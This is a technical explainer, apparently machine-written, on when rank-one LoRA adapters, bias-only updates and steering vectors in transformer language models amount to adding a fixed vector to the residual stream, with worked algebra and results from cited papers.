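# Rank-one adapters, bias-only updates and steering vectors: when a small weight change amounts to adding a vector

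## What are rank-one adapters, bias-only updates and steering vectors?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text. Developers can change this behaviour by fine-tuning, which changes the weights, or by steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds something to the activations while the model runs. Rank-one adapters and bias-only updates are about the smallest forms of fine-tuning in use, and a steering vector is the simplest form of steering. With changes this small, it becomes hard to distinguish changing the weights from changing the activations.

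### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The worked example is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

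Each layer, or block, has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each sublayer takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output vocabulary matrix, which has one row per token, to get a score for every possible next token.

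Weight matrices do most of the work in between. A matrix W turns an input vector x into Wx, and a bias term, where the model has one, adds a constant vector c, so that the output is Wx + c. The product Wx differs from token to token, while c is always the same. In Llama the attention sublayer has four matrices (query, key, value and output) and the MLP has three. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write this kind of MLP as

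MLP(h) = W_down( φ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h ).

The gate and up matrices expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the result back to 4,096. Only two of the seven matrices, attention's output matrix and the MLP's down matrix, write to the residual stream. The effect of changing either one reaches the stream directly, while the effect of changing any of the other five goes through further computation first.

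### LoRA and its smallest case

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each new task produces a complete new copy of the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that the change fine-tuning makes to a matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W and trains only a correction ΔW = BA, where A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands these back to full size. B starts at zero, so the correction initially has no effect on the model's behaviour. On GPT-3, where the full rank was as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, though they adapted only attention matrices and kept the MLPs frozen.

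With r = 1 the two matrices shrink to two vectors:

ΔW = b aᵀ, and therefore ΔW x = (a · x) b.

At each token, the adapter computes the dot product of its read vector a with the input x. This number, a · x, is the adapter activation. The adapter multiplies its write vector b by the activation and adds the result to the matrix's output, so the text can change only the size and sign of the multiple of b. If the activation is 3 at one token, 0 at the next and −1 at a third, the adapter adds 3b, then nothing, then −b.

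Papers assign the letters A and B differently. In Hu and colleagues' notation, A reads and B writes, but *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses AB for the update, which swaps the roles. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) notes that replacing (a, b) with (−a, −b) leaves a rank-one adapter unchanged, so its experiments score each direction at both signs. Doubling a and halving b also leaves the adapter unchanged. A positive activation can therefore be interpreted only together with the write vector it multiplies.

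A rank-one adapter computes a single number at each token, which makes it convenient to inspect. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put one on each of the seven matrices in every layer of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. This gave them 448 adapter activations to record and inspect at each token. One of these activations responds consistently to the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it.

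### Bias-only updates

*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) appeared in June 2021, the same month as LoRA. It froze the weight matrices of BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in masked words, and trained only the bias terms and a small classifier on top. The biases make up 0.08 to 0.09 percent of BERT's parameters. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the smaller BERT averaged 82.4 with this method and 82.3 with full fine-tuning. Training a random selection of the same number of parameters gave 78.5, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain how well the biases did. Full fine-tuning scored higher when there was more training data.

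BitFit is only partly a precursor to today's steering vectors, because the biases that changed most don't write to the residual stream. They belonged to the query matrices and to the matrices that expand the input inside the MLP. Training only those two kinds of bias still gave an average score of 81.1.

Bias-only training also needs biases to train. The configuration printed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) shows that Llama-3.1-8B has none in its attention or MLP sublayers. A bias-only update to such a model must therefore add new constant vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) adds one trainable vector to the residual stream at the end of every layer and freezes all the original weights. It uses "steering vectors" and "biases" interchangeably for these vectors.

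*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a BitFit bias from a steering vector by where each is usually added. The bias usually enters before the sublayer's output joins the residual stream, whereas the steering vector usually enters afterwards. This difference affects how the training signal reaches each one.

### Steering vectors and other directions

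A steering vector is a fixed vector v that somebody adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour:

h → h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. There are two common ways to get one. A contrastive vector needs no training. One runs the model on two sets of texts, say friendly and hostile replies, averages the activations for each set at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Sinii and colleagues trace this approach to work by Turner and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues in 2023. A trained steering vector comes from gradient descent: one starts with some vector, measures a loss or a reward while the model runs with it, and adjusts the vector to improve the result. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 72 pairs of answers per concept, one answer in each pair bringing in the concept ("terms related to apple trees", for instance) and the other leaving it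 out.

Probe directions resemble steering vectors, but they are used to read a model's activations without changing the model. A probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true, and its direction is the weight vector w in the score w · h. A direction that detects a property well may not produce that property when added to the activations, and vice versa. In a rank-one adapter, the read vector works like a probe direction and the write vector like a steering vector, and the two are trained together.

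Researchers mostly compare two directions by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 would be far above chance. But real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, so the similarity expected by chance can be higher than it is for random directions.

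The logit lens translates an internal vector into words by multiplying it by the output vocabulary matrix, as if the model ended at that layer, and checking which tokens get the highest scores. Sinii and colleagues use a variant that takes the cosine between each steering vector and each token's row in the matrix. They say the method's main weakness is that it ignores what the later layers do to the vector. This hardly matters for a vector added near the end of the model, but it could matter a lot for one added at layer 2 of 32.

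### Two kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. For a problem x with a written solution y, the loss is the sum of −log p(y_t | x, y_<t) over the tokens of the solution, so training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The sum gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to the mathematics or to the wording around it. Ward and colleagues trained their adapter this way on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1, a model that works through problems at length before it answers.

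Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires a way to check the result but no example solutions. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Morris and colleagues use a popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. They drew four attempts per problem on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model has to produce the reasoning itself, so training has nothing to reinforce if all of its attempts fail.

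Either method can train all the weights, only an adapter, or only a vector. Researchers often report recovery, the share of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning that a smaller update closes. In Ward and colleagues' results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model scored 23.3 percent, the rank-one adapter 50.0 and full fine-tuning 60.0, so the adapter's recovery was 73 percent. A poor full fine-tuning run narrows the gap and so inflates the recovery of every smaller update.

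### Counting parameters, and what the count leaves out

The dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B are public, so the size of each update follows by arithmetic.

| What training may change | Trained numbers | Share of the model | Write vectors | Amount added varies by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 8,030,261,248 | 100% | no fixed number | yes |
| Rank-one LoRA on all seven matrices in every layer | 2,621,440 | 0.033% | 224 | yes |
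| One vector per layer | 131,072 | 0.0016% | 32 | no |
| Rank-one adapter on a single down matrix | 18,432 | 0.0002% | 1 | yes |
| One vector at a single layer | 4,096 | 0.00005% | 1 | no |

Morris and colleagues round the rank-one LoRA's parameter count up to 3 million. Sinii and colleagues give the same figure of 0.0016 percent of parameters for one vector per layer in an 8-billion-parameter model.

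People who discuss small updates tend to conflate four properties that can vary separately: the number of trained parameters, the rank, the number of directions, and whether the update depends on the input.

TinyLoRA, the method behind the 13 parameters in Morris and colleagues' title, takes the dominant directions that each weight matrix already has, combines them in fixed random mixtures, and trains only how much of each mixture to add. Many matrices can share the same trained numbers. Llama 3 70B has 560 matrices of the kind that LoRA adapts, and with full sharing a single trained parameter would alter all of them. Thirteen parameters shared this way would each have effects throughout the model, so they don't correspond to a single direction or to 13 directions.

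Rank is a property of a single matrix, so a "rank-one LoRA" on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B is 224 separate rank-one changes, each with its own write vector. Wu and colleagues also use "rank-1" for a plain steering vector, which has no read vector.

A rank-one adapter with a single write vector b can still add different directions to the residual stream at different tokens. The adapters in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* are on an up matrix, inside the MLP, so they add (a · x) W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b) to the stream, where σ is the nonlinear function. The direction of this vector changes from token to token because the gate's values do. The same kind of adapter on the down matrix would add only multiples of a single fixed vector.

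A steering vector adds the same vector at every token where it is applied, whatever the input. A rank-one adapter adds a vector scaled by a · x, which may be large at a few tokens and close to zero at the rest. The word "steering" doesn't always mean adding a fixed vector, because Adila and colleagues use it for any learned change to activations, including changes that depend on the activations.

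### The claim and where it came from

This report examines a mathematical claim and an empirical one. The mathematical claim is that a small enough weight change can be the same operation as adding a vector, exactly in some cases and approximately in others. The empirical claim is that trained adapters behave like steering vectors, and that such vectors can produce a whole trained behaviour, including much of the improvement in mathematics that comes from reinforcement learning. Many researchers conclude from this that the training was elicitation, meaning that it brought out an ability the base model already had and taught it nothing new.

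That last idea is the oldest of the three. In 2021, Ben-Zaken and colleagues asked how much fine-tuning teaches new capabilities rather than exposing existing ones, and they took the success of training only bias terms as support for the second view. Hu and colleagues proposed the low-rank hypothesis that same year, mainly to save memory. Contrastive vectors followed in 2023. By 2024, researchers were training steering vectors by gradient descent. Sinii and colleagues cite a post from that year by Mack and Turner for the view that LoRA adapters are "adaptive steering vectors", or vectors whose strength depends on the input.

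The two lines of work converged on reasoning models in 2025, when Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and Ward and colleagues trained their rank-one adapter on transcripts. Ward and colleagues also tried steering with their adapter's directions, with inconclusive results. In 2026, Adila and colleagues stated the claim more formally by matching small weight changes to small activation changes term by term. They also showed that fine-tuning and steering can express different functions.

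## When is a weight change exactly the same as adding a vector?

A weight change is the same as adding a steering vector if it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream at every token of every text. For the two matrices that write to the stream, attention's output matrix and the MLP's down matrix, one line of algebra can check this. For the other five matrices, the answer depends on what lies between the matrix and the stream: a weighted average for the values, a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights summing to one) for the queries and keys, and a nonlinear gate inside the MLP. Averaging leaves a constant vector unchanged, but its effect after the softmax or the gate generally isn't constant.

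### A bias on a matrix that writes to the stream

Take the down matrix W. Let z be its input at some token, and let h be the residual stream just before the MLP's output joins it. Without a bias, the stream after the layer is h + Wz. With a bias c it is

h + (Wz + c) = (h + Wz) + c.

The left side is the edited model, and the right side is the original model with the steering vector c added at the end of the layer. The two sides differ only in where the brackets go, so they are equal at every token and for a c of any size. Every later layer therefore receives the same input. The same argument applies to attention's output matrix, except that the vector is then added after attention and before the MLP.

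Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues train one vector at the end of each layer, which is therefore the same as training a bias on each down matrix.

The equality has two conditions. The first is that the steering code adds the same vector at every token, as a bias does. Steering code can also skip some tokens, such as those of the prompt, or switch between vectors. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which is about image generators, selects the vector by the stage of generation and by whether the current pass uses the prompt, which a single ordinary bias can't do. The second condition is that nothing comes between the matrix and the stream. Google's Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so a bias on its down matrix gets rescaled by a different amount at each token.

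### A rank-one change to the same matrix

For an input z, a rank-one adapter on the same matrix adds (a · z) b instead of a constant vector c. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* therefore describes the adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

For example, suppose a matrix turns three numbers into two, the write vector is b = (0, 2), and the inputs at two tokens are (10, 1, −1) and (11, −2, 3). The result depends heavily on the read vector.

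| Read vector a | Adapter activations | Vectors added |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 10 and 11 | (0, 20) and (0, 22) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 and −2 | (0, 2) and (0, −4) |
| (3/31, 1/31, 0) | 1 and 1 | (0, 2) and (0, 2) |

The adapter in the top row is close to the steering vector (0, 21), with an error of about 5 percent at each token. The adapter in the middle row pushes the two tokens in opposite directions, so no steering vector comes close to it. The best constant vector is the average, (0, −1), which is off by 3 at each token. Both adapters have the same write vector and rank, and each has five parameters.

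On these two inputs, the bottom row is exactly a steering vector. Requiring a · z = 1 at T tokens gives T equations, with one unknown for each entry of a. Inputs to the down matrix of Llama-3.1-8B have 14,336 entries, so for any 14,336 linearly independent inputs, some read vector a makes the adapter's output exactly constant. If someone chooses a to make a · z constant on a few thousand tokens, the fact that it is constant there is no evidence about other text.

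The rank of the shifts doesn't distinguish a rank-one adapter from a steering vector. Stacking the shifts at T tokens as the rows of a matrix gives a rank-one matrix in both cases. This shows that the shifts all lie along a single direction, but checking whether the amount is also constant requires looking at the distribution of a · z.

Projecting a direction out of a matrix's output is also a rank-one weight edit, because for a unit vector w, (I − w wᵀ)W = W − w(Wᵀw)ᵀ, which has b = −w and a = Wᵀw. Wu and colleagues suppress a concept by removing the projection only where it is positive, which no fixed change to W can do. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) convert steering vectors into rank-one edits of selected components, so that the effect is no longer the same for every token.

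### When the amount is nearly constant

A bias can be written as a rank-one change. If every input is given an extra coordinate fixed at 1, then Wz + c is the output of a wider matrix whose last column is c. Adding that column is a rank-one change whose read vector picks out the constant coordinate. So a rank-one adapter on an ordinary matrix can imitate a steering vector to the extent that the inputs already have a constant, nonzero component along some direction.

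How well it can do so depends on the mean input z̄ and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. The adapter activation splits into two parts,

a · z = a · z̄ + a · (z − z̄).

The first part gives a steering vector, (a · z̄) b. The second part varies from token to token, with a standard deviation of √(aᵀΣa). The relative error of the imitation is therefore √(aᵀΣa) / |a · z̄|. If Σ is invertible, the smallest possible error is 1/√(z̄ᵀΣ⁻¹z̄), achieved when the read vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹z̄. The imitation is good if the inputs have a large mean in some direction along which they vary little.

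The simplest case is an outlier coordinate, one that is large and nearly the same for all inputs, like the first coordinate in the example. Anyone who knows its typical value can write a steering vector v into the weights without training. They set b = v and make a zero everywhere except at that coordinate, where it is 1 divided by the typical value. In the example the typical value is 10.5, so for v = (0, 2) the adapter adds about (0, 1.90) for one input and (0, 2.10) for the other. This could be useful with software that accepts LoRA adapters but can't add vectors to activations.

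Language models do have outlier coordinates, though the best-known ones fit the construction only partly. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than the others. Their values stay largely the same whatever the input, and the model depends on them as bias terms. But in LLaMA2-7B they appear in two fixed coordinates and only at the starting token and the first period or line break. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which has no special starting token. Once an outlier has formed at a token, that token's hidden state keeps nearly the same direction and length through the middle layers, across different tasks and inputs.

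This constancy holds across texts, but the construction needs it to hold across tokens. A read vector aimed at one of LLaMA2-7B's two coordinates would give a huge activation at the start of the text and a small one nearly everywhere else, so the adapter would add its vector at only one or two positions. To act as a steering vector at every token, the adapter must read a coordinate that has a large mean at every token.

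A further difficulty is that the outliers are in the residual stream, and neither of the two matrices that write to the stream takes it as input. The down matrix takes the MLP's hidden units, and attention's output matrix takes the outputs of the heads.

According to Sun and colleagues, attention concentrates on the outlier tokens, which creates an implicit bias in the attention output. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises the evidence that the outlier tokens' values contribute nearly the same vector at every receiving token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) measured how close such updates come to a single direction, using the stable rank. This is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it equals 1 if all the updates are multiples of one vector. The stable rank was about one in the layer that broadcast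 the value of the sink (a token that draws most of the attention), while a second layer produced updates of higher rank.

At a layer of the first kind, a rank-one adapter on attention's output matrix could use the sink's value vector as its nearly constant coordinate. The amount added would still vary with the attention weight on the sink. If that weight is 0.6 at one token and 0.9 at another, the adapter adds 1.5 times as much at the second. A sink with a very small value vector would also be a poor choice, because the vector a would have to be large to compensate, which would amplify any other input along a.

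In some older models, the constant coordinate is exact. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies entry i by a learned gain γ_i and adds a learned bias β_i. Before the gain, the entries always sum to zero, so a read vector with entries 1/γ_i gives the same number, Σ β_i/γ_i, at every token of every text. Unless that number is zero, a rank-one change to a matrix that takes LayerNorm's output can be exactly equivalent to adding a bias. Llama's normalisation, RMSNorm, neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias, so this construction doesn't work for it.

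The discussion so far covers what a rank-one adapter can do. Whether training produces constant solutions is an empirical question, and works such as *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) are relevant to it.

### The other five matrices

The table gives the effect on the residual stream, at the point where the sublayer writes to it, of changing each kind of matrix.

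| Matrix | Adding a constant to its output | A rank-one change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, MLP down | the same constant | fixed direction, varying amount |
| Value | a constant | fixed direction for each head, varying amounts |
| Key | no effect, unless the model rotates keys by position | direction depends on the context |
| Query | direction depends on the context | direction depends on the context |
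| MLP up | direction depends on the gate | direction depends on the gate |
| MLP gate | direction depends on the token, effect not proportional | the same |

**Values.** For each token i, an attention head computes a weight A_ij for every token j that i can see, and outputs the weighted average of their value vectors, Σ_j A_ij v_j. Suppose a bias adds the same vector u to every value. Because the weights sum to one,

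Σ_j A_ij (v_j + u) = Σ_j A_ij v_j + u.

A value bias u passes through attention unchanged, whatever the attention weights are, and the head's part of the output matrix, W_O, maps it to the fixed vector W_O u. A value bias is therefore exactly a steering vector at the attention output, but not every steering vector there can be produced by a value bias. In Llama-3.1-8B the values have 1,024 entries in total, so value biases can produce vectors in at most a 1,024-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. A bias on the output matrix can produce any vector in the stream.

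Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used the same derivation to interpret a vector they had trained at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They added it separately to the query, key or value input of each head in the last layer. It had little effect in any single query or key, but adding it to the values of one head accounted for the whole difference between a vector that bypassed attention and one that went through the layer normally. Their derivation ignores the normalisation before attention, which matters in their case because the trained vector enters the stream before that step. A bias added directly to the values doesn't require this assumption.

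A rank-one change to the value matrix adds (a · x_j) b to the value of token j, where x_j is that token's input. In a single head this shifts the output at token i by

(Σ_j A_ij a · x_j) W_O b.

With a single attention head, the added vector has a fixed direction, and the amount added is an attention-weighted average of the adapter activations at all the tokens that token i can attend to. But a real value matrix serves many heads, each with its own attention weights and its own part of the output matrix. A rank-one change therefore adds one fixed direction per head, in proportions that vary from token to token, so the total can change direction between tokens. A constant added to the values avoids this complication because the attention weights sum to one in every head.

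Adding the same vector u to every key doesn't change the attention pattern, unless the model rotates its keys by position. The attention score between tokens i and j is q_i · k_j / √n, where q and k are the query and key vectors and n is their dimension. Adding u to every key adds the same amount, q_i · u / √n, to all of token i's scores, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) uses this argument to prove that the key bias is redundant. Llama and Qwen, however, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A constant added before the rotation then contributes a different amount for each distance between tokens, which changes the attention pattern.

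**Queries.** Adding a constant u to every query adds u · k_j / √n to the score for token j. Because this amount varies with j, it changes the attention weights, multiplying the ratio of the attention on token j to that on token j′ by exp(u · (k_j − k_j′) / √n). *DISCO* (2025), which steers models by adding vectors to queries, keys and values, derives a similar result, that attention moves towards tokens whose keys align with the added vector.

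The output then shifts by Σ_j (A′_ij − A_ij) v_j, where A′ holds the new attention weights. The direction of this shift depends on the values in the context. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens and the query bias raises the first one's weight from 0.50 to 0.73. If the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output shifts by (0.23, −0.23). If they are (1, 0) and (0, −1), it shifts by (0.23, 0.23), at a right angle to the first shift. If the two values are equal, the output doesn't shift.

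*ReasonCACHE* (2026) gives a geometric version of this limit. If all the value vectors in a context lie on one line, changing the queries or keys can't move the head's output off that line, because the output is still an average of the same values. The inputs in this example also lie on one line, so an update of any rank to the value matrix, which acts through those inputs, only moves the values to another line. A constant added to the values doesn't depend on the inputs, but it moves all the outputs by the same amount, so it can't separate one class of tokens from another.

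In BitFit, the biases that changed most were on the queries and on the MLP's expanding matrices. A bias at either site is not the same as a steering vector, so BitFit's success is only weak evidence that steering vectors are enough. Namazifar and colleagues argue that the value bias matters more than the query bias, which is consistent with the algebra, but a bias can change a lot in training without being the most important one.

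### The linear-attention result

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026) proves this contrast between writing and routing for linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, in which the weight on token j is q_i · k_j. It shows that a rank-one update to the value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along a single fixed direction, whatever the data. When the update is to the query or key matrix instead, the direction depends on the context, so how much the update resembles steering depends on the distribution of inputs.

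Without the softmax, the reason is easy to see. A rank-one change b aᵀ to the value matrix shifts the output at token i by

[Σ_j (q_i · k_j)(a · x_j)] W_O b,

where only the number in brackets depends on the text. The same change to the query matrix gives

(a · x_i) Σ_j (b · k_j) W_O v_j.

Here b is now inside the sum, so the direction of the shift is a mixture of the values in the context. If many contexts have similar mixtures, the shifts will look like steering even though nothing in the weights fixes their direction. A key update gives a similar expression, (q_i · b) Σ_j (a · x_j) W_O v_j.

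The experiments in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* agree with the theorem. Value and output updates produced shifts of exactly rank one, while query and key updates produced shifts less concentrated in one direction and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effects didn't simply add to those of the value and output changes. This matters for ordinary LoRA, which often trains all these matrices together.

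The weights in linear attention don't sum to one, so a bias on the values adds a varying multiple of a fixed vector. Softmax attention weights do sum to one, so the same bias adds a constant vector.

### The up and gate matrices

A constant c added to the output of the up matrix adds

W_down( φ(W_gate h) ⊙ c )

to the stream. This is proportional to c, but its direction changes from token to token with the gate's values, as it does for a rank-one adapter on the same matrix.

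A bias added to the gate matrix's output passes through the nonlinear function, so its effect isn't even proportional to its size. The simplest such function turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the gate's value at one hidden unit is −3, a bias of 2 raises it to −1, and the function's output is still 0. If the value is 1, the same bias raises the output from 1 to 3. Doubling the bias to 4 would raise the first unit's value from −3 to 1, so its output would rise from 0 to 1. Llama's function is smooth, so its units switch on gradually, but the effect of the bias still depends on each unit's starting value.

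Adila and colleagues show that, to first order, a small shift in the MLP's input has the same form as a small change to the up and gate matrices. Such a shift leaves out the term (ΔW_down) m, where m is the vector of hidden units. When ΔW_down is rank-one, this term is (a · m) b, again a multiple of the fixed direction b, and one can supply it by adding a vector after the MLP.

### Normalisation and the skip connection

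Every sublayer has a normalisation step at its entrance, so a vector that is fixed in the residual stream is no longer fixed after that step. RMSNorm divides the stream h by the root mean square of its entries, r(h), and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If we ignore the gain, adding a steering vector v changes the sublayer's input from h/r(h) to (h + v)/r(h + v). The division shrinks v by an amount that depends on the token, and it also rescales h.

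Suppose v = (4, −3) and, to keep the numbers simple, normalisation divides a vector by its length instead of r. At a token where the stream is (3, 4), adding v moves the normalised input by a distance of 0.77. Where the stream is (30, 40), ten times as long in the same direction, adding v moves it by only 0.10. Adding a vector that points in the same direction as the stream doesn't change the normalised input, since (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same after normalisation. The original v stays in the stream and reaches the next layer unchanged.

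This can make a large difference in practice. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate steering vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21 percent, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5 and 38.2 percent. Moving the layer-24 vector to just after the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25 closed the gap to layer 25. A trained vector may therefore do badly at one layer more because of the next normalisation step than because a single direction is not enough for the behaviour.

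The skip connection carries the stream around a sublayer and adds it to the sublayer's output. Adding a constant vector c to the MLP's output before this addition gives the same result as adding c to the stream afterwards. Placement does matter for steering that depends on the activation it changes, because a linear function of the MLP's output depends only on what the MLP has just written, while the same function applied after the skip connection depends on the whole stream. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 percent as large as the layer's full output.

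Wu and colleagues argue that the placement also changes the gradient, and therefore the result of training. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at some token. For a steering vector w with strength α, the gradient with respect to w is αg. For a bias b inside the layer, they consider a stream of the form h + f(Wh + b), where f is whatever lies between the bias and the stream. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to b is J_fᵀ g, where J_f is the matrix of f's derivatives. The formula in their appendix has an extra factor of Wᵀ, which looks like a mistake, because b is added after the multiplication by W.

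Their conclusion that the two gradients point in different directions is right for a bias on an up or gate matrix, and for a bias on Gemma 2's down matrix, where f is the normalisation of the output. For Llama's down matrix, f is the identity and so is J_f, so the bias and the steering vector have the same gradient apart from the factor α. If α = 1 and both training runs use the same starting point and optimiser, they are identical at every step.

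A rank-one adapter trains differently from a steering vector, even where it could represent the same vector. The gradient for a constant vector is the unweighted sum of g over the tokens, while the gradient for b is the sum of (a · z) g. Tokens with a large adapter activation a · z therefore count for more, and tokens with a negative activation change b in the opposite direction. LoRA usually starts with b at zero and a at random, so the first step for b weights the tokens arbitrarily, and a doesn't change until b is nonzero.

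### After the write site

The effect of a rank-one change to an attention output or MLP down-projection matrix has a fixed direction only where the matrix writes to the residual stream. The next layer's normalisation, softmax and gate are nonlinear, so its response to the same shift differs from token to token, and it adds that response to the stream. The original vector is still there, but with a growing remainder that depends on the text.

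Sinii and colleagues measured this drift by adding a trained vector at one layer, recording the resulting change in the stream at every later layer, and computing the cosine similarity between each token's change and the average change. When they added the vector at the first layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the similarity was 0.96 one layer later, fell to 0.54 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the similarity for a first-layer vector fell faster, to 0.24 by layer 11, then also recovered to 0.57.

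A similarity of 0.31 means that only about a tenth of the shift's squared length lies along the average direction. Someone who records activations at layer 25 could therefore find shifts in many directions and conclude that the weight change was complicated, even though it only added one constant vector at the first layer. A test of whether an adapter is equivalent to a steering vector has to measure the shift at the point where the adapter adds its output.

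## How closely can steering imitate fine-tuning in general?

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices, and the resulting shift in the residual stream differs from token to token, so no constant vector can reproduce it. Adding a different vector at each token can, if each vector is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. Adila and Cooper call this the oracle in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*. It is useless as a method because it requires the fine-tuned model. How well practical steering can imitate fine-tuning therefore depends on how simple a rule can produce roughly the right vector at each token.

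### Two small changes to one MLP

Adila and colleagues start with a single gated MLP and compare a small change to its weights with a small shift of its input. Write g = W_gate h and u = W_up h, so that the hidden units are m = φ(g) ⊙ u and the output is y = W_down m. If fine-tuning changes all three matrices slightly, the output changes by

Δy ≈ (ΔW_down) m + W_down[ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_gate h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_up h) ],

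where φ′ is the slope of φ. If steering adds a vector δ to h and leaves the weights alone, the output changes by

Δy ≈ W_down[ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_gate δ) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_up δ) ].

The two brackets have the same form, and they are equal if W_gate δ = ΔW_gate h and W_up δ = ΔW_up h. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are 28,672 equations in the 4,096 entries of δ, so an exact solution will rarely exist. Matching only the final output is easier, since it has 4,096 entries.

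The term (ΔW_down) m has no counterpart in the second formula. A shift of the input can change the output only through the original down matrix, and Adila and Cooper conclude that matching the full update this way is very hard or impossible. Their formal condition for a match is that (ΔW_down) m must lie in the space of outputs the shift can reach. This condition may rule out little for a single token, because Llama's down matrix maps 14,336 numbers to 4,096 and its columns probably span every output direction. But each token needs its own δ, and some tokens may need a large one.

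Both formulas become less accurate when δ is large because they are first-order approximations, which drop the products of changes. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies a gate value of 2 by an up value of 3 to get 6. If an update raises both values by 10 percent, the product is 7.26 and the first-order estimate is 7.2. If it doubles both, the product is 24 and the estimate is only 18. The equivalence therefore holds for small updates but not necessarily for large ones.

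Steering after the MLP can supply the missing term directly. Let V be a matrix that reduces the MLP's output y to r numbers and U a matrix that expands them again, and let the steering add UVy. Since y = W_down m,

UVy = (U V W_down) m,

which is exactly a rank-r change to the down matrix, whatever its size. With r = 1 it is a rank-one adapter that writes along U and has the read vector W_downᵀVᵀ.

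### After the whole block

Adila and colleagues put their own adapter one step later, after the skip connection adds the stream to the MLP's output. If s is the stream at that point, the adapter changes it to s + UVs. A second version puts a nonlinear function between V and U. ReFT, an earlier steering method, also makes a low-rank change to the residual stream, but the directions it writes must be perpendicular to one another, and users choose the layers by trial and error. In the main comparison below, ReFT acts on every layer too.

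This is steering only in the paper's broad sense of the word. The adapter has rank 8 in the main experiments, and what it adds depends on the input, so these results don't show that a constant steering vector can do as well.

An adapter at the later position reads the whole stream, not only the MLP's output. In the extreme case where W_down is zero, an adapter that reads only the MLP's output can add only a constant. But the adapter at the later position receives only the sum of the MLP's output and the rest of the stream. If the two occupy overlapping directions, a linear adapter can't fully separate them and may fail to reproduce what an adapter on the MLP's output would do.

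Weight updates and steering after the block also differ in which functions they can express. If a layer computes x + WF(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function, changing W gives x + (W + ΔW)F(x), which leaves the first term unchanged. Linear steering after the block gives (I + S)(x + WF(x)), which must apply the same transformation to both terms.

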